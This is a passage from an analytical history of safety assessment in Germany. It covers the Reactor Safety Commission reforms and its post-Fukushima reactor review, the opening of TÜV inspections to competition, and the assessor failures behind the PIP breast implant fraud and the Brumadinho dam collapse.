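The old statute had listed the specialist fields that the RSK should cover. The new one required members to represent the whole range of views defensible under the state of science and technology. This requirement resembles the Wyhl judgment of 1985, which obliged authorities to consider dissenting scientific opinions, but a commission can meet it without including, for example, an expert on welds. The Free Democrats asked whether all the previous fields were still represented. The government replied only that the commission had enough expertise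 and could call in outsiders, which suggests that some fields had lost their specialist.

The government said it had cut the number of members to streamline the work. Its case for changing the publication rule was weaker. The minister had been required to publish the RSK's recommendations in the official gazette, but the new statute made this optional, although state authorities would still receive them and anyone could ask for a copy. The government promised to publish every result anyway. If it intended to do that, it had no need to remove the duty, and a later minister could have used the new wording to keep an awkward recommendation out of the gazette.

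The Free Democrats also quoted Erwin Lindauer, a former RSK member, who had told a newspaper that the radiation protection commission was now merely an instrument of the phase-out. He criticized the wrong commission, since nine of its 14 members had served on the old commission, compared with two of 14 on the RSK.

In October 1999 Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Hesse, all led by Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party, set up their own commission, the ILK. It had ten members from Germany, France, the United States, Sweden and Switzerland (ILK 2001). Including foreign members was a good idea, since a French engineer had less to gain from pleasing a German minister. But the three governments wanted to keep their reactors, and they chose the ILK's members just as Trittin had chosen those of the Reactor Safety Commission.

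In July 2000 the ILK disputed the federal government's safety reasons for a phase-out. It pointed out that German reactors had run for 590 reactor-years by the end of 1999 without radiation harming health or the environment. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if a core melted once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, there would be a 55% chance of no meltdown in 590.

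### A dispute about jammed control rods

The best test of whether the new members changed the RSK's technical conclusions is a dispute about an unlikely accident in which something goes wrong in a pressurised water reactor and the control rods fail to drop into the core to stop the chain reaction. Operators had to show that the reactor would survive this.

In the worst case, according to ILK (2005), the main feedwater supply fails at full power and every control rod jams. The steam generators can no longer remove enough heat, so the water in the reactor circuit heats up, expands and pushes up the pressure. The hotter, less dense water slows the chain reaction, which limits the rise, and safety valves let out steam. After about three minutes the steam generators have largely boiled dry, and the pressure usually reaches a second, higher peak. Meanwhile, pumps inject boron, which absorbs neutrons.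 After 10 to 15 minutes the power is low enough to shut the plant down in an orderly way.

German practice limited the pressure in the circuit to 1.3 times its design value. This limit became harder to meet when operators wanted to use more highly enriched fuel or more plutonium, because the chain reaction in such cores may slow less as the water heats up. Some plants therefore switched off the main coolant pumps automatically. With less water flowing through the core, the water heats up faster and slows the chain reaction sooner. The operators relied on this effect in their calculations.

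In September 1998 the old RSK left the rules unchanged but asked for a check on whether a different core design could make the pump shutdown unnecessary. One option was to add more gadolinium, another neutron absorber, to the fuel. In May 2001 the new RSK recommended that operators should in future have to prove the plant safe without counting on the pump shutdown. It considered this the state of science and technology and cited American and French practice.

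The ILK disagreed, finding that none of the countries it had compared assumed the failure of working equipment that the accident had not affected. It argued that switching off the pumps was reliable and did no harm, and that the accident was extremely rare anyway. GRS had estimated that the chance of the rods failing to drop was less than nine in ten million per attempt, and that accidents of this kind would happen less than once in five million years of operation. The operators added that extra gadolinium would not be enough for every core and would make the fuel less productive.

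The ILK's argument from foreign practice was good, but the GRS estimate is weak evidence. Confirming such a low failure rate from experience alone would take more than three million successful attempts in a row. There is also little data on common-cause failures like a fault that jams all the rods at once. Because the fuel weakened the reactor's own tendency to slow down, there was some reason to want a margin that did not depend on another automatic switch.

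The new RSK was stricter than the old one, but both had worried about the same weakness. The new membership may explain the difference. The RSK may also have grown impatient, because as far as the ILK knew, the operators had not reported to it on the question in more than two years. The votes of Hartel and Thomas, who had sat on both commissions, would be better evidence. If they supported the stricter rule in 2001, the critics were probably not solely responsible for the change.

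### Lothar Hahn at GRS

Hahn later became technical and scientific director of GRS, a post Adolf Birkhofer had held for many years. Lindner (1999) reported in *Der große Atomumstieg* that Heinrich von Pierer, head of the reactor manufacturer Siemens, had tried to keep Birkhofer at GRS. A reactor manufacturer should have no say in who runs the government's safety experts, and von Pierer's interest would have confirmed what critics already believed about GRS.

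According to GRS (2005), Hahn was appointed in December 2005 to chair the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's committee on the safety of nuclear installations, a body of senior scientists and engineers. Birkhofer had chaired it from 1978 to 1982. Most OECD countries had not decided to give up nuclear power, so this appointment is better evidence of Hahn's standing among specialists than his appointments in Germany under a government that shared his views.

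Hahn kept working with critics. He was the peer reviewer for *Defizite und Regelwerksabweichungen des Atomkraftwerkes Gundremmingen* (Mertins 2016), which assessed the safety of a Bavarian plant for the Greens.

### Two months to review 17 reactors

The critics still had advisory roles under the next government led by Christian Democrats. When the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, Michael Sailer of the Öko-Institut was chairing the Nuclear Waste Management Commission, which had advised the federal ministry since 2008. Three days later, Baden-Württemberg's Christian Democratic premier appointed five experts to review his state's reactors, including both Sailer and Lindauer, the former RSK member who had attacked Trittin's reforms. The panel found varying safety margins in all the plants and suggested improvements.

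On 17 March 2011 the federal environment ministry (BMU) asked the RSK to review all 17 German power reactors. BMU's *IRRS follow-up mission Germany 2011* (2011) gives the timetable. The RSK agreed its list of topics on 30 March, and the operators received a questionnaire on 5 April, with 16 days to answer. The RSK finished its assessment criteria only on 28 April, a week after the answers were due. It wrote its findings at a four-day meeting in May and presented them on 17 May, two months after the request. By comparison, GRS had spent eight years on Phase B of its risk study, which covered one reactor.

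The RSK asked how far an event could exceed what a plant was designed for before the plant suddenly lost control of the fuel. It set three levels of robustness above the basic requirement for natural hazards and failures of power or cooling, and three degrees of protection for aircraft crashes and other accidents caused by people. The first degree required a plant to withstand the crash of a small fighter jet, the Starfighter. The second required it to withstand a heavier fighter, the Phantom, and a medium-sized airliner, and the third a large airliner.

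An English translation of the RSK's summary is attached to Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a letter from an American campaign group. The results for five of the reactors show how much they varied by topic:

| Topic | Biblis A and B | Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 | Emsland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Level 3 | Level 1 or higher, if the operator supplies proof | Level 3 |
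| Long loss of grid and standard emergency power | Level 1, if the operator supplies proof | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Loss of cooling water supply | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Aircraft crash | Degree 1 not yet proved | Degree 1 not yet proved | Phantom crash proved, airliner not yet proved |

Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1, which were among the oldest plants, did better on cooling water than Emsland, one of the newest, because they had separate backup systems. The RSK warned against adding up the levels because it had not checked whether a Level 2 for flooding meant the same as a Level 2 for a power cut.

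The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) found German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. All had at least one additional power supply and more emergency generators, at least two of which were protected against external events. Unterweser was the only plant that could not reach Level 1 for flooding based on the documents presented. The RSK recommended mobile generators, protected connection points for them on the outside of buildings, and a source of cooling water that would survive a disaster.

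The commission acknowledged that it had mostly postulated its criteria because there was no time to derive them scientifically. It also reported that most operators had not given enough information to show whether their batteries would last through a power cut of ten hours or more. The RSK assumed that each plant matched its licence and had made all the required improvements, and left it to the state authorities to confirm this. The ministry had also asked whether the plants' designers had planned for severe enough events, which was the question that mattered most at Fukushima, but the RSK had not yet examined it.

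### Did the phase-out follow from the review?

The RSK did not recommend closing any plant. Its chairman, Rudolf Wieland, spoke of "a great degree of robustness", according to the news site The Local. No plant, however, got the top grade on every criterion. The Blue Ridge group nevertheless told an American advisory committee that the report had informed the decision to phase out nuclear power and that the decision had a sound technical basis.

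The dates make this hard to believe for the reactors that closed first. On 15 March, two days before the RSK received its task, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the states concerned agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months and to keep Krümmel, which was already offline, from restarting. That summer, parliament permanently closed the same eight reactors.

The review gave some support for closing the seven oldest reactors. None of them had been shown to have more than the first degree of protection against an aircraft crash, while all the others could withstand the crash of a Phantom jet. But Krümmel, which was one of the others and reached Level 2 for flooding, was closed too. The findings fit better with Parliament's decision to let the remaining nine reactors run for up to eleven more years, which would have been hard to justify if the RSK had found an urgent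 danger.

The government also had advice from an ethics commission, whose members included academics and bishops, according to the broadcaster DW. Less than a year earlier, the same government had extended the reactors' operating lives, and the RSK had since found nothing that made German plants look much more dangerous. Merkel and her ministers had changed their minds about how much residual risk the country should accept, a question that could not be settled by engineering review.

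### The rules today

Trittin's requirement for a range of opinions has outlasted several changes of government. In its national report for the 2026 review meeting, BMUKN states that the commissions must be independent and qualified and must reflect the range of technical and scientific opinion. Their statutes require members to give their views neutrally and on a sound scientific basis. The secretariat, once at GRS, is now at BASE, the federal waste-safety office, so GRS no longer prepares the meetings of a commission that may have to discuss GRS's work.

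The minister still chooses the members and therefore decides which opinions the RSK includes. A mixed membership has also not won over every critic. After the RSK gave its view on two Belgian reactors in May 2018, the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt objected in an open letter, *Belgische Rissereaktoren bleiben brandgefährlich* (2018), that nobody had yet proved the reactors safe.

Finding members for the RSK may become harder than balancing defenders and critics of nuclear power among them. In February 2026 the RSK and its two sister commissions, the SSK and ESK, warned in *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt* that Germany had for years been on the way to losing its expertise in their fields. That loss would affect both camps, because a young physicist now has little reason to spend a career on reactor safety, whether to defend the plants or to criticise them.

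## The end of the TÜV regional monopolies

For decades after the Second World War, only the Bavarian TÜV could inspect a steam boiler in Munich, and only TÜV Rheinland could inspect one in Cologne. Around 2000, Germany opened most of this work to competitors, and owners began to choose their own inspectors. State ministries still chose the nuclear experts, but those experts now had to compete for their other customers.

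### One TÜV per region

The post-war system rested on a 1953 amendment to the trade code, according to Moritz's *Überwachungsbedürftige Anlagen* (2024), a lecture on the law of hazardous equipment. The federal government decided which equipment needed permits and inspections, and the states approved and supervised the inspectors. The federal list came to include boilers, pressure vessels, lifts, gas filling plants and installations where an explosion could occur.

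The states legally recognised individual engineers, not companies, as official experts to carry out inspections. In practice, these engineers nearly always worked for the regional TÜV. The government also fixed the fees, so a TÜV could not win customers by charging less.

The monopoly had small gaps. Publicly appointed and sworn experts could inspect two kinds of hazardous equipment, lifts and drinks dispensers, if they belonged to an organisation, according to the government's answers to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständigenwesen in Deutschland* (2000). Professional bodies estimated in 2000 that Germany had about 15,000 of these sworn experts, out of more than 25,000 experts of all kinds.

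The monopoly protected strict inspectors, because a boiler owner who disliked the findings could not switch to another inspection body. It also meant that an owner could not leave a TÜV after waiting weeks for a careless inspector. A state dissatisfied with its TÜV would also have had trouble replacing it.

### Cars first, then boilers and lifts

Competition came to vehicle inspection first. By the 1990s a car owner could go to a TÜV, to its rival DEKRA or to one of several organisations of self-employed engineers. In 2000 the federal government closely linked the growth of Germany's free professions to this change, which was a strong claim because those professions also include doctors and lawyers.

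On 6 July 2000 the Bundestag passed an amendment to the Equipment Safety Act that did the same for hazardous equipment. "Approved inspection bodies" (*zugelassene Überwachungsstellen*) would replace the individually recognised experts. To become one, an organisation first needed accreditation, which formally confirmed that it was competent and impartial, and then designation by the state. Moritz calls this the break in the history of outside inspection.

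The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, worried that self-employed experts would lose out. The government replied that sworn experts would be able to inspect every kind of hazardous equipment, as long as they worked within an approved body. The law did not prescribe the body's legal form or its contracts with inspectors, so a group of independent engineers could set one up.

The move from recognising persons to approving organisations had a drawback that the government's reply did not mention. When the state recognised an engineer personally, his employer could not take that recognition away. Under the new system he inspects because an approved company assigns him the work, and a manager who finds him too strict can assign it to somebody else.

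The new system took years to introduce. The ordinance on industrial safety came into force on 3 October 2002 and replaced eight older ordinances on hazardous equipment. Its text, *BetrSichV 2002* (2002), gave owners of equipment already in use until 31 December 2007 to adopt its operating rules. The states also had to organise approvals. North Rhine-Westphalia's ordinance of January 2005, *ZÜSV NRW* (GV. NRW., 2005), sent applicants to the ZLS, the states' shared central office, and limited approvals to five years.

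Owners could not freely choose their inspector until a separate transition period ended. They could then choose a new body for every task, according to the *Leitlinien zur Betriebssicherheitsverordnung* (2008), guidelines from LASI, the states' committee on workplace safety. Since 16 July 2021 a federal Act has governed approvals, and the two-stage procedure no longer applies. BAuA, a federal institute, now publishes the list of approved bodies, according to its *Safety and health protection for employees and other persons in danger areas*.

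### What an approved body has to prove

The 2002 ordinance, in its later wording, required an approved body to have at least €2.5 million of liability insurance and a quality system with regular internal audits. The body also had to be able to inspect everything in at least one broad group of equipment, such as all lifts, which stopped companies from taking only the easy jobs. Inspectors could not do work that compromised their impartiality.

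The rule on pay came closest to addressing leniency. An inspector's pay could not depend on the results of inspections, or directly on how many he carried out. Because the rule barred only a direct link to the number of inspections, a company could still pay a fixed salary, schedule twelve lift inspections a day and promote the people who kept to the schedule.

Large firms could also have their own inspection departments approved, though not for lifts. The department had to be separate from the people who designed, ran or maintained the equipment, and it could work only for its own firm. These rules improve on the clause under which Oldenburg let some boiler owners inspect themselves in 1894, but the inspector and the plant manager still have the same employer.

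In 2000 the German Accreditation Council was a voluntary forum that took no binding decisions, and the government wanted to leave it to competition whether individual experts sought accreditation. Since 2010 Germany has had a single national accreditation body, DAkkS. Accreditation now has legal effect for companies that test products. Under a 2021 Bundestag bill, an accredited company is presumed to meet the legal requirements so far as the relevant standards cover them. Other EU countries have two weeks to object to an accredited company, compared with two months for one without accreditation.

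An accreditor can check whether a company trains its inspectors, carries insurance and keeps proper records. It is much harder to find out whether an inspector passed a worn lift cable to keep the business of an owner with 300 other lifts, because the records would look the same as those for a good cable.

### What owners can choose

Some boilers and filling plants needed a permit under the 2002 ordinance. The owner had to attach an opinion from an approved body to the application. The permit counted as granted if the authority did not prohibit installation within three months, or a longer period in justified cases. At a nuclear plant, the ministry commissions the opinion after it receives the application, and a delay in its decision does not allow the operator to start work.

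Owners also proposed the intervals between inspections, within maximums set by the ordinance, and an approved body checked them. For a large steam boiler, the maximums were one year between external inspections, three years between internal ones and nine years between strength tests. Oldenburg's limits for stationary boilers had been two, six and six years, so the modern limits were stricter except for the strength test.

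If an owner wants an internal inspection every three years and the approved body thinks two years is the longest safe interval, the boiler may run for two years, and the body has to tell the authority about the disagreement. The authority then decides. It can ask a second body for an opinion at the owner's expense, but the owner has to agree to the choice of that body. The section also does not stop the owner from asking around beforehand and hiring a body that accepts three years. Under the states' guidelines, the body only compares its own interval with the owner's and does not have to review the safety assessment behind the owner's choice.

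The best safeguard was section 20 of the ordinance, which required an approved body to tell the authority immediately about any defect that endangered people. The authority would still have that report if the owner then switched to another inspector. But LASI explains that the duty did not apply when the same company carried out an inspection that the law allowed any "qualified person" to do. A defect found in such an inspection could be just as dangerous, and it is hard to see why the authority should not be told about it.

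### Have inspectors become more lenient?

The case against competition is that the person who wants to pass the inspection chooses and pays the inspector, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors invented pollution readings. Nineteenth-century boiler owners had a reason to want a careful inspection because an explosion could well ruin them, but the owner of a block of flats may have less reason to want one for a lift they may never use.

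Supporters of competition can point to benefits beyond lower prices. A state can threaten to withdraw approval from one of several companies much more credibly than from the only TÜV in the region. A new inspector may see what his predecessor had stopped noticing. Competition also makes it possible to compare inspectors.

Defect rates alone cannot settle the argument, because the share of lifts with dangerous defects falls both when lifts improve and when inspectors overlook more. An authority could learn more from lifts that change inspectors. Suppose 1,000 lifts move from company A to company B. A found dangerous defects in 20 of them at the last inspection, and B finds them in 60. If the rate among the lifts that stayed with A has hardly changed, A has probably been missing defects. If B instead finds dangerous defects in only five, either the owners have made a lot of repairs or they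 moved to B because it is more lenient. An authority could make this comparison every year with little more than a good register of lifts and inspection results.

Such a register would also help with the more basic problem of uninspected lifts. Marks (2018), in *Anlagensicherheits-Report 2018*, reported that owners had failed to present about 100,000 lifts for legally required inspection. The approved bodies knew nothing about the condition of these lifts and could only appeal to the owners. Passengers could help by looking for the inspection sticker, which every lift has had to display since 2015.

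These figures, including DEKRA's, come from the inspection companies, which would earn money from 100,000 more inspections. But it would be strange to invent such a problem, and it is serious even if the true number is half as large. The figures are not evidence that competition made inspectors lenient, since nobody inspected these lifts at all. Competition may, however, have made the lifts harder to trace. When a lift disappeared from the files of a monopoly TÜV, the TÜV had good reason to ask why, whereas a company with rivals may assume that one of them got the job.

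Oldenburg had dealt with this in 1894 by requiring the boiler association to tell the state whenever a boiler left its supervision. The 2021 Act provides for a uniform register of hazardous equipment, but according to Moritz the detailed rules were still being planned in early 2024.

The TÜVs' trade association also commissions surveys on how much the public trusts its members. High trust is good for business and probably sincere, but it is poor evidence that inspectors are strict, because an elevator passenger can see the inspection sticker but not the cable.

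Competition has probably made some inspectors more lenient about defects that are expensive to repair and easy to overlook. The duty to report dangerous defects limits this leniency, because an inspector who ignores an obvious one risks his company's approval. The duty has less effect on judgement calls, such as whether a worn part will last until the next inspection.

### From associations to international companies

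The TÜVs prepared for competition by merging and turning their operations into companies. TÜV Rheinland set up a stock corporation in 1993 and merged with the TÜVs of Berlin-Brandenburg in 1997 and the Palatinate in 2003. TÜV SÜD brought together the associations of Bavaria and the south-west, including the one in Mannheim. TÜV Nord combined those of Hamburg, Hanover and Essen.

The old associations survived as shareholders, directly or through holding companies. RWTÜV's *Annual Report 2019* shows that one of them had moved far from boilers. RWTÜV GmbH, the holding company linked to the Essen association, owned 36.1% of TÜV Nord. That stake brought in €15.4 million in 2019, about half of the RWTÜV group's pre-tax earnings. Most of the group's own sales came from settling claims for insurance companies and similar clients, and it also tested mobile devices.

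Another subsidiary, Consulectra, advised energy utilities on technical and business questions. Its sales were only €5.5 million, too little to be a major concern. But through it, a major shareholder of a TÜV that assessed nuclear plants also earned money advising the energy industry. A ministry relying on that TÜV should have wanted to know whether Consulectra's clients included the operator of the plant being assessed.

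TÜV Rheinland opened its first foreign subsidiary in 1970 under Kuhlmann, who later defended the Kalkar breeder. Since 2012 it has usually done at least as much business abroad as in Germany. In 2024 it had revenue of €2.71 billion, 52.4% of it from abroad, and 16,400 of its 25,900 employees worked outside Germany. Its operating profit was about 8% of revenue. TÜV Nord had revenue of €1.37 billion in 2021, and TÜV SÜD, the largest of the three, takes in more than €3 billion a year.

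Nuclear work can only be a small part of the TÜV companies' business. In early 2011 Germany still had 17 power reactors. At the federal ministry's estimate of 30 to 40 people per plant, including officials, the work required at most 680 people, which is under 3% of TÜV Rheinland's workforce today. Companies this large can afford to lose a nuclear contract. A reactor accident after a careless opinion would also damage their brand in dozens of countries.

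### Why the nuclear contracts changed less

Reactor operators gained no right to choose their nuclear assessors, and the ministry remained the TÜV's customer. The TÜV had never had a strict legal monopoly in this field, because the Atomic Energy Act lets a ministry consult any suitable expert. This allowed Jochimsen to hire a Swiss engineering company for part of the work at Kalkar.

The local TÜV kept its position because it knew the plant and had a permanent staff of specialists. A newcomer would have had to recruit such people before earning anything. It is unclear how often the states put these agreements out to tender. A tender would have given them some idea of the alternatives, but with only a handful of qualified bidders, it might not have brought in anyone new.

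Awarding tenders mainly on price would have been a mistake, because the easiest way to make a safety assessment cheaper is to check less. The ministries had little reason to choose that way, since the operator reimbursed the expert's bill. A state that picked the cheapest TÜV would have saved the power company money while itself bearing the risk of a worse opinion.

Liberalisation made it easier for an operator to punish a strict TÜV by taking away its non-nuclear work. A power company that also had coal and gas plants could now hire DEKRA to inspect their boilers and pressure vessels, or apply to have its own inspection department approved.

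## Breast implants and the Brumadinho dam, where clients chose their TÜV assessor

Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU could choose their assessors years before German lift owners could. Member states designate companies called notified bodies, and a manufacturer picks one and pays it to check that a product meets EU law. A breast implant cannot go on sale in the EU without a notified body's certificate. TÜV Rheinland certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) while PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. In September 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD working for the mining company Vale declared the Brumadinho dam stable. It collapsed four months later, killing about 270 people.

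### How PIP got past its assessor

The fraud came to light in 2010. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, a note by British barristers, estimates that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received the implants. The implants ruptured more often than other makes, and nobody had cleared their gel for use in the human body.

TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's design dossier and its quality management system, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The dossier describes the product, including the gel. The quality system is the factory's procedures for making sure that every implant matches the dossier. An auditor can read the procedures, watch people work and sample the paperwork without learning what is in the implants. In its defence, TÜV Rheinland maintained that its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process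 and never to check the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the drums of the wrong gel. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

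Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued. She argued that unannounced audits, product tests and a proper review of the records could have exposed the fraud, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Reviewing the records would probably have been the cheapest of these. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes from the approved supplier, two thirds of the implants must contain something else.

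TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018), but that is hard to accept. PIP could have forged its invoices, but an auditor could have asked the supplier how much gel it had sold to PIP, and a laboratory could have tested the gel from a few implants. More plausibly, the checks TÜV Rheinland thought it had to make could not have detected the fraud.

### The 2017 judgment

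Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what those checks had to include. The EU court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did, according to the court's press release.

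The two parts of this answer work poorly together, because the best evidence against PIP was in its implants and purchasing records. A notified body that examined neither was unlikely to find the evidence that would have obliged it to examine them. The rule works better when the warning comes from others, such as surgeons who keep having to remove ruptured implants.

The judges also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients. They left it to national law whether a patient could sue one (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

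### One fraud, different rulings

French and German judges had already given different answers. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeals court overturned the ruling in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay back their damages. In October 2018 the French Supreme Court issued six decisions that sent claims back for another hearing in Paris.

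The women then won two large cases. In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled for more than 13,000 of them and awarded each €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That comes to about €39 million. The judges found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the obvious gap between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. In May the Paris appeals court also found negligence, and about 2,700 women were due compensation, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). In *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal in the scope of the* (2021), TÜV Rheinland stressed that the judges had dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs.

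TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the French judgments of 2021 as very different from one another. Both sides appealed against them. The French Supreme Court issued four more decisions in May 2023, ten years after the first ruling in Toulon.

The plaintiffs lost in every German court. The regional court in Darmstadt dismissed the last claim in September 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) lists more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, including one by the Federal Court of Justice, and adds that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

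Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, traces the split to disagreement about what a certifier has to do. The Aix judges were right that comparing the gel with the implants would have exposed PIP. Their finding is harder to reconcile with the 2017 judgment, unless TÜV Rheinland already had a reason to examine PIP's records. The German result fits that judgment better, but under it a company whose job was to protect patients gives them little protection.

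### Stricter rules for notified bodies

The European Commission reacted before most of these rulings. In a 2013 recommendation, reprinted by Lexaris, it noted that notified bodies were interpreting the same rules differently. It asked them to make unannounced audits in addition to their regular assessments, but the recommendation was not binding. After the 2017 judgment, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported new uncertainty about whether such audits were necessary.

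The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted later in 2017, settled the question by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on product samples. For the riskiest devices, the notified body also had to check, where appropriate, that the amount of material matched the number of finished devices, a check PIP would have failed. A lead auditor could not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing each notified body before it was designated.

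Five years is still a long interval. PIP made the implants from 2001 to 2010, so it would have had at least one unannounced audit in that time. But if the 400,000 women had received their implants at a steady rate, about 220,000 would have had them after five years. The comparison of materials and products was part of regular surveillance, so it could have stopped PIP sooner.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, but it is harder to be lenient when the law lists the checks.

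### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

The dam at Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near Brumadinho in the state of Minas Gerais, held back tailings, the wet waste from processing ore. Vale needed a declaration that the dam was stable and hired TÜV SÜD's subsidiary to provide it.

Engineers express a slope's stability as a safety factor, which is the strength holding the slope in place divided by the load pushing it downhill. At 1.0 the slope is about to slide. The margin above 1.0 has to cover everything the engineers don't know, such as a weak layer between two boreholes. That margin matters a lot for tailings because they can suddenly lose most of their strength when saturated with water.

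For a sudden failure of this kind, good practice was a safety factor of at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, the engineers calculated about 1.09. At 1.3, the dam would still stand if its material was up to 23% weaker than assumed, but at 1.09 it could fail if the material was only about 8% weaker, and nobody knows the strength of mine waste that precisely.

The complainants think TÜV SÜD's staff then saw that the dam did not reach the necessary factor and, instead of refusing the declaration, adopted a new and faulty method of calculation. Their account is reported in *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, a profile by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies.

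In a May 2018 email that Brazilian investigators later obtained, an engineer at the subsidiary expected the dam to fall short of the minimum safety factor of 1.3. The engineer wrote that strictly speaking the company could not sign the stability declaration, and expected Vale to press the company, as always, to say whether it would sign. The email alone doesn't prove that the declaration was false, because an engineer can complain about a client and still give an honest opinion. But the engineers knew that a refusal could stop the mine and that Vale could give its next contract to another firm.

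A new method can be legitimate, and GRS also lowered its estimates for Biblis B partly through better analysis. Changing the method after a bad result is more worrying, because an engineer who tries enough methods will probably find one that gives the answer the client needs. The subsidiary could have protected itself by agreeing the method and the minimum factor in writing before the calculation.

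According to Brasil de Fato, Brazilian authorities fined Vale for conduct that included having a stability declaration issued although the dam's safety factor was below recommended practice. They also found that Vale had not told the authorities about an incident in June 2018, during the installation of deep drains in the dam, that Vale itself considered serious. The mining regulator therefore lacked information that both Vale and its assessor should have taken seriously.

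### Proceedings in Brazil and Munich

State prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people in 2020, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice later ruled that the case belonged in a federal court, as *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds* reported. The federal hearings began only on 23 February 2026, according to *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026), a chronicle by the regional federal court (TRF6). The case covers 272 homicides, including the unborn babies of two women who died. Itabira Online reports that the hearings are due to last until May 2027. Separate cases cover the environmental charges against the two companies.

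In April 2026 the Superior Court allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive to resume (Agência Brasil, 2026). Engineers from both companies, three of them from TÜV SÜD (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026), asked the same court to end their prosecution, but it refused in June (Correio da Manhã, 2026). One defendant had argued that a federal police report revealed a circumstance missing from the indictment that might break the causal link between his actions and the deaths. The panel unanimously rejected his appeal, according to a bulletin from the federal prosecutors (MPF, *Informativo 5/2026*, 2026). The prosecutors had argued that his point would require a closer look at the evidence, so he can still raise it at trial.

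In Munich, more than 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD's German parent company for over €600 million. Close relatives of the dead are seeking about €680,000 each, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The court is applying Brazilian law, and an attempt to settle in 2021 failed.

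The claimants argue that without the declaration there would have been evacuations and limits on the mine's operation, and many people would not have been below the dam. This is a strong argument, since about 250 of the dead worked for Vale. It is less certain that Vale would have moved everyone in the four months before the collapse, given that it had not disclosed a serious incident. It might also have looked for another assessor.

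TÜV SÜD has always denied the allegations and maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. This may be a good legal defence, but a declaration can meet a weak legal standard and still describe a dangerous dam as stable.

The second dispute is over whether the parent company shares responsibility for what happened in Brazil. The court summoned two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer as witnesses for early December 2026. It particularly wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether he could have judged the dam from them. In late November the court was still waiting for the technical opinions it had commissioned, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, a report by the Catholic news agency KNA.

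Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 but had brought no charge by 1 December 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR. ECCHR is a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint. In May the prosecutors expected to finish the investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The limitation period ends in January 2029. TÜV SÜD had stopped offering dam inspections by January 2021, Insurance Journal (2021) reported.

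### Comparison with nuclear licensing

| | German nuclear plant | PIP | Brumadinho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | State ministry | PIP | Vale |
| Who pays? | Ministry, which reclaims the cost from the operator | PIP | Vale |
| Who fixes the scope? | Ministry | EU law sets a minimum, and the notified body plans the audits | Brazilian law sets a minimum, and the contract with Vale covers the rest |
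| Who reads the report? | Ministry officials | Mainly PIP and the notified body | Mainly Vale, while the regulator relies on the declaration |
| Who decides? | Ministry | The notified body, by granting or refusing the certificate | Vale, unless the regulator intervenes |

At PIP, the scope of the audits probably mattered more than who chose the assessor. If a French ministry had picked TÜV Rheinland and paid it through a public account, as German ministries do for nuclear opinions, the auditors could still have announced their visits and never opened an implant. Being paid by the client may explain why an assessor doesn't volunteer for extra work, but nothing in the rulings suggests that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial gel and kept quiet.

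At Brumadinho, the engineers allegedly did know that the dam fell short. Appointment and payment matter much more there, because the engineers depended on the company that would lose most if they refused to sign. It also matters who reads the report. A German TÜV would have had to report a safety factor of 1.09 to the ministry at once, and an official there would have had an obvious reason to question it. The Brazilian regulator might have questioned it too if the engineers had sent their calculations and doubts along with the signed declaration.

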